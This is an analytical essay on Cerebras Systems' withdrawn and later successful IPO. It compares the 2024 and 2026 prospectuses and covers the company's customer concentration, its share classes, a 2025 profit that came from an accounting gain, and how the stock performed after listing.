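ION Analytics' *Cerebras works toward 2Q IPO launch as business scaled significantly* reported in early 2026, citing four sources, that Cerebras planned to file publicly in the second quarter and possibly launch the IPO in April. Two of the sources said the company had already begun "testing-the-waters" meetings, in which a company privately gauges large investors' interest before formally offering shares. One source said the banks wanted more certainty about the valuation, which had nearly tripled since September. Another had seen estimates that net revenue could approach $1 billion in 2026.

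The Information also reported that Cerebras had notified Delaware, where it is incorporated, that it was creating preferred shares at a deep discount to its last private round. The publication suggested that these shares might attract investors before the IPO. There is no sign that Cerebras sold any of them. The preferred shares outstanding at the end of 2025 plus those sold in the Series H equal the number that Cerebras planned to convert at the IPO.

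### What was already under way in October 2025

By April 2026, Cerebras had a much stronger case for going public than when it withdrew. Some of the improvement came from work it had started before October 3, but the largest deals came later.

| | By October 3, 2025 | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Inference cloud | Five data centers opened that year | Commitment to deliver 750 megawatts to OpenAI |
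| OpenAI | Talks since August | Contract signed December 24 |
| AWS | Already using Cerebras's technology, according to Cerebras | Term sheet in March 2026 |
| G42 | Share purchase lapsed, but still a customer | Warrants in December and April |
| Private funding | Series G at $36.23 a share | Series H at $89.02 a share |

No public evidence suggests that Cerebras was negotiating the AWS term sheet or the Series H when it withdrew. The Series H price also reflected a contract that OpenAI had not yet signed in October. These deals made the second filing more attractive, but they are poor evidence of why Cerebras withdrew the first.

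Feldman said in January 2026 that talks with OpenAI had begun the previous August, after Cerebras showed that OpenAI's open-source models ran more efficiently on its chips than on GPUs, according to The American Bazaar, which cited Reuters. The companies had therefore been talking for about two months when Cerebras withdrew its registration on October 3. Cerebras may have withdrawn partly because it hoped to return with OpenAI as a customer, although Feldman did not link the talks to the withdrawal.

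Cerebras does not seem to have treated the OpenAI contract as certain, however. In October it was still completing sales of Series G shares at less than half the price investors would pay in the Series H. If it had been sure of getting the contract, it would have had good reason to raise less money at that price and wait for a better one. Its finance chief, Robert Komin, and its chief operating officer, Dhiraj Mallick, each sold about $1 million of shares in the employee buyback. They might have waited to sell if they had expected the price to more than double by the end of the year.

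These sales are only modest evidence. Cerebras needed money for data centers whether or not OpenAI signed, and it may have agreed on the Series G price before the talks got far. Mallick sold less than 2% of his holding, so he could still gain far more from a higher share price than he gave up by selling early.

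## What was different in the second prospectus, and how did investors receive it?

Cerebras's final prospectus, dated May 13, 2026, showed six and a half times the annual revenue in the 2024 filing and far more business under contract. But the company still earned most of its revenue in Abu Dhabi, and most of its future sales again depended on one buyer, this time OpenAI. Investors bought $6.4 billion of shares at $185 each. By the end of November, those shares had lost almost half their value.

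### The two prospectuses compared

| | September 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest full-year revenue | $78.7 million (2023) | $510.0 million (2025) |
| Latest full-year net result | Loss of $127.2 million | Profit of $237.8 million |
| Largest customers | G42, with 87% of revenue in the first half of 2024 | MBZUAI, with 62% of 2025 revenue, and G42, with 24% |
| Future sales | $1.43 billion commitment from G42, mostly not yet firm orders | $24.6 billion under contract, mostly with OpenAI |
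| Common shares | Voting and non-voting | One vote, 20 votes and non-voting |
| Main risks | Losing G42's orders, export licenses, reliance on TSMC | Late delivery to OpenAI, shortage of data centers, reliance on a few customers |

The $24.6 billion is Cerebras's remaining performance obligations, an accounting measure of revenue under signed contracts that a company has not yet earned. It equals about 48 years of sales at the 2025 rate. G42's $1.43 billion commitment is not the same measure.

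Cerebras calculated this total as of December 31, 2025, when the OpenAI contract was one week old. Since the company values that contract at more than $20 billion, all its other customers together account for at most about $4.6 billion. A prospectus with accounts ending in September 2025 could not have included the contract in the total.

The 2026 prospectus also presented Cerebras mainly as a supplier of fast inference, which the company said was up to 15 times faster than leading GPU-based services on open-source models. Cerebras estimated its potential market at $251 billion in 2025 and $672 billion by 2029. In a letter at the front of the prospectus, the founders wrote that their early machines "struggled to find a home" because the market was not ready. They dated the surge in inference to early 2025, months after the first prospectus, which supports the company's argument that its old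 filing described an earlier stage of the business.

### Had Cerebras become less dependent on a few customers?

MBZUAI bought about $316 million of products and services in 2025, G42 about $122 million, and all other customers about $71 million. The two Abu Dhabi customers together accounted for 86% of revenue, almost the same share as G42 alone in the first half of 2024.

Cerebras invoices MBZUAI and G42 separately and reports them as two customers. But MBZUAI's $350 million order in September 2024 counted toward G42's commitment, so I would not treat them as customers who independently decided that Cerebras's computers are worth buying.

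MBZUAI's becoming the largest customer may not reflect much new demand. Before the first prospectus became public, MBZUAI had placed an order larger than all of its 2025 purchases, and Cerebras was still delivering prepaid machines in 2025. Much of the 62% could therefore come from that order.

According to Futuriom's *Cerebras Shares Soar in Chip IPO* (2026), the April filing named G42, AWS, OpenAI and MBZUAI as anchor customers. OpenAI and AWS were future buyers, but they accounted for at most part of the 14% of 2025 revenue that did not come from G42 and MBZUAI.

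The 2026 prospectus also uses "customers" in two senses. In the audited accounts, it means the parties that Cerebras invoices. Elsewhere, it usually means the organizations that use the technology, including those that reach it through another company's cloud. Including these users makes the customer list longer and more varied but doesn't change who pays Cerebras.

Cerebras wrote in the prospectus summary that its ten largest customers of 2025 had increased their combined spending by about 80% within a year of first buying. Two of those ten supplied 86% of all revenue, so the figure mostly reflects their spending and shows little about whether the other eight bought again.

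The OpenAI contract made an American company with a binding commitment Cerebras's largest future buyer. But Cerebras still depended on one customer, and the sums were far larger.

### Who controls the company

Buyers in the IPO received Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while existing shareholders held new Class B shares, which carry 20. The 30 million shares in the main offering made up about 14% of the company but carried 0.8% of the votes. Executives, directors and holders of more than 5% owned about 38% of the shares and had 50.8% of the votes, so a fairly small group could decide most questions if it voted together.

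This arrangement can weaken over time. According to the *Description of Capital Stock* section of Cerebras's April filing, a Class B share normally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it. All remaining Class B shares convert six months after the last of four named founders, including Feldman, is no longer an employee or director.

The third class, Class N, has no votes. It includes G42's new shares and those that OpenAI and AWS can earn through their warrants. A Class N share normally becomes a voting Class A share when its holder transfers it, so anyone who buys these customers' shares would be able to vote them.

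### Why the 2025 profit is misleading

Cerebras's business lost more money in 2025 than in 2024, but the company went from a large net loss to a net profit because of the accounting for the shares that G42 had agreed to buy.

Cerebras had promised to sell G42 22,851,296 shares at $14.66 each. By the end of 2024, it valued each share at $30.56, or $15.90 more than G42 would pay. Across all the shares, that difference came to $363.3 million, the size of the forward contract liability at that point. Cerebras had recorded each increase in the liability as a loss.

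When the purchase lapsed in April 2025, Cerebras removed the liability from its books and recorded the same $363.3 million as a gain, though it received no money. The 2024 charge was larger, at $401.3 million, probably because an existing shareholder had used a similar right to buy at a fixed price.

| $ million | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 290.3 | 510.0 |
| Gross profit | 122.7 | 199.1 |
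| Operating expenses | 224.2 | 344.9 |
| Operating loss | −101.4 | −145.9 |
| Forward contract liability | −401.3 | +363.3 |
| Other income, less tax | +21.1 | +20.4 |
| Net result | −481.6 | +237.8 |

Without the liability, Cerebras would have lost $80.3 million in 2024 and $125.5 million in 2025. It made a net profit of $285.6 million in the first half of 2025, when it recorded the gain, and lost $47.8 million in the second half.

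Cerebras reported a profit for 2025, but its revenue still did not cover its operating costs. The operating loss grew by 44% while revenue grew by 76%, so the loss fell from 35% of revenue to 29%. Part of that fall came from lower share-based pay. On the company's own measure, which excludes that pay, the operating loss rose from 15% of revenue to 19%. Research spending increased by $85 million, and sales and marketing costs more than tripled to $70.6 million. Heavy spending is normal for a company expanding this fast.

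Some press reports gave the 2025 profit as $87.9 million, but that was only the part assigned to common shares. Most of Cerebras's owners then held preferred shares, which entitled them to part of any dividends paid to common shareholders. Accounting rules require a company in this position to calculate earnings per common share by dividing its profit between the two groups as if it were going to pay all of it out. Cerebras assigned $150.0 million to the preferred shares and $87.9 million, or $1.64 a share, to the common ones. It paid out neither amount, and the split did not change the company's total profit. The preferred shares converted into common shares at the IPO.

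### The offering

Cerebras was seeking $3.5 billion when Bloomberg reported the terms of the offering in early May. On May 13, it sold 30 million shares at $185, raising $5.55 billion. The underwriters then bought all 4.5 million additional shares available to them, which brought the total to about $6.4 billion. Cerebras (2026) called the offering the largest semiconductor IPO ever. The proceeds were eight times Renaissance Capital's estimate for the offering Cerebras had withdrawn.

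Cerebras avoided having to update its accounts again by one day. Its latest balance sheet was dated December 31, 2025, and under the 134-day limit it could support an offering until May 14. The SEC declared the registration statement effective on May 13. Cerebras published its first-quarter results on June 23, almost six weeks after the listing.

Cerebras's shares began trading on Nasdaq on May 14, reached about $390 during the day, and closed at roughly $311, about 68% above the offering price. VentureBeat's *Cerebras stock nearly doubles on day one* put the company's value at $100 billion. Cerebras had about 223 million shares outstanding after the offering, worth about $87 billion at the day's high, so the $100 billion figure must include shares that did not exist yet, such as those covered by employee options and OpenAI's warrant.

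The first-day jump is only weak evidence that Cerebras could have charged more. Selling all 34.5 million shares at that day's closing price would have raised another $4.3 billion, but investors might not have bought the whole offering at that price. Only about 16% of the company's shares had been sold in the IPO, most other holders had agreed not to sell for a time, and a limited supply can push the price up sharply. Later trading suggested that the $185 offering price was too high.

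### Results since the listing

Cerebras has kept growing since the IPO, though more slowly by standard accounting. It prefers to report "core" revenue, which adds back the cost of customer warrants and leaves out data center costs that customers reimburse.

| 2026 | Revenue | Growth from a year earlier | Core revenue | Growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $193.4 million | 94% | $191.3 million | 92% |
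| Second quarter | $180.1 million | 74% | $209.9 million | 103% |
| Third quarter | $210.8 million | 55% | $230.9 million | 70% |

Core revenue is useful for judging how much computing Cerebras sells, but it leaves out the cost to other shareholders, whose stakes are diluted when customers get shares for next to nothing. In the second quarter, the warrants reduced hardware revenue by $28.0 million, to $54.1 million, leaving a gross profit of only $1.0 million on hardware.

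The company lost $450.5 million that quarter, compared with $14.0 million in the first, mainly because of share-based pay. Many employees held stock awards that could vest only once Cerebras was public, so the IPO triggered a large expense. The gross margin was also weak, at 14% under standard accounting and 41% on the core measure.

Cerebras' *Form 8-K* (2026), which contains the second-quarter results, reports $25.4 billion in remaining performance obligations at the end of June, $0.8 billion more than six months earlier. The company earned $373.5 million in revenue over those six months, so its new business was worth roughly $1.2 billion, a lot for a company of this size but small next to the OpenAI contract. Cerebras still listed its dependence on OpenAI, G42, MBZUAI and AWS as a risk.

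Management said it planned to more than triple revenue in 2027. Cerebras had contracted for over 600 megawatts of data center capacity by the end of that year and had spent $548.9 million on property and equipment in six months. It had $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments, including restricted cash. Money was no longer an immediate obstacle to serving OpenAI, but Cerebras still had to get the data centers finished and the machines made.

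Cerebras published mixed third-quarter results in November. 24/7 Wall St. reported that revenue fell slightly short of analysts' forecasts, and that the loss of $0.67 a share was far larger than the $0.14 they had expected. Cerebras still raised its forecast for 2026 core revenue to $940–960 million, up from the $880–890 million it had forecast in August.

To reach that, Cerebras needs a very strong final quarter. It forecast revenue of $310 million to $330 million for those three months, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026). That would be about a third of the year's total. Feldman also said that revenue from a new agreement with Microsoft could begin in the first quarter of 2027, which would give Cerebras another very large American customer.

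### The share price by December 2026

On November 11, before those results, Cerebras's shares closed about 45% below the IPO price and 74% below their first-day high, as reported in EconoTimes' *Cerebras Stock Adds 12.7% but Remains About 45% Below IPO Price* (2026). Nvidia's shares were about 29% below their October peak that day, so some of the decline may reflect a wider retreat from AI chip stocks, although Cerebras had fallen much further.

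The new forecast and the Microsoft agreement lifted the stock by 17%, according to Wheatley's *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (2026). But on November 30 the shares closed at $99.56, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Systems Rises 5.65% Yet Closes Below Daily EMAs* (2026), slightly lower than before the results. AWS's warrant lets it buy shares at $100, so AWS would have gained nothing by exercising it at that day's closing price.

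The next day, Cerebras and Nvidia announced a multiyear partnership to split inference between their machines. Under the plan, Nvidia's GPUs will process the user's prompt and Cerebras's systems will generate the answer. Cerebras's shares rose about 26% during trading, to around $125, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026). That was still about a third below the IPO price.

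Analysts were more optimistic than the market. The 13 who covered Cerebras had a median price target of $207, more than twice the November 30 close. The shares already traded at about 53 times expected earnings for the next 12 months, compared with 25 for AMD, so investors were still paying for growth that Cerebras had yet to deliver.

### How much did the company's value rise?

The valuations in headlines are hard to compare because they are based on different share counts, about 224 million for the Series G and 258 million for the Series H, including some shares that Cerebras had not issued. At the IPO price, the 215.1 million shares listed in the final prospectus as outstanding after the main offering were worth $39.8 billion. With employee awards, customer warrants and other shares excluded from that count, the total is about 308 million shares worth $57 billion, before subtracting what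 holders would pay for the added shares.

For a fairer comparison, the last column below applies each price to the same 185.1 million shares, the total in the final prospectus before adding the new shares sold in the IPO.

| | Price per share | Headline or market value | Value of the same 185.1 million shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series G, September 2025 | $36.23 | $8.1 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Series H, February 2026 | $89.02 | $23 billion | $16.5 billion |
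| IPO, May 2026 | $185.00 | $39.8 billion | $34.2 billion |
| November 30, 2026 | $99.56 | $24.2 billion | $18.4 billion |

On this basis, Cerebras's value rose about two and a half times between the Series G and the Series H, and doubled again by the IPO. The headline figures overstate the first increase and understate the second. At the IPO price, a Series G investor's shares were worth five times what they had paid, and on November 30 they were still worth 2.7 times the purchase price. By then, a Series H investor was only 12% ahead, and anyone who had bought at the first day's close had lost about two-thirds of their money.

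### Did withdrawing make Cerebras more valuable?

The main known cause of the rise in Cerebras's share price from $36.23 to $185 was its contract with OpenAI. Cerebras's revenue was also growing quickly, largely because it was delivering machines to existing customers. The rise began just after Cerebras withdrew its filing, but nothing suggests that OpenAI would have refused to sign if the filing had stayed in place, and the two companies had started talks while the old S-1 was still on file.

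If Cerebras had listed that autumn, news of the contract would presumably have raised its share price instead. Existing shareholders would have received most of the same gain.

One measurable advantage of waiting was that, after good news, Cerebras could sell fewer shares to raise the same amount. The Series H brought in about $1 billion for 11 million shares. At the Series G price, Cerebras would have needed to sell 28 million, leaving its existing owners with a smaller part of the company. But this advantage came from delaying the sale, which Cerebras could have done without withdrawing the old S-1.

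The delay could also have gone badly. In October 2025, Cerebras had no signed contract with OpenAI and could not know how eager investors would be the following May. If the talks had failed, or if the November 2026 fall in AI chip stocks had come a year earlier, Cerebras would have been trying to sell shares while 86% of its revenue came from Abu Dhabi and its operating loss was widening.
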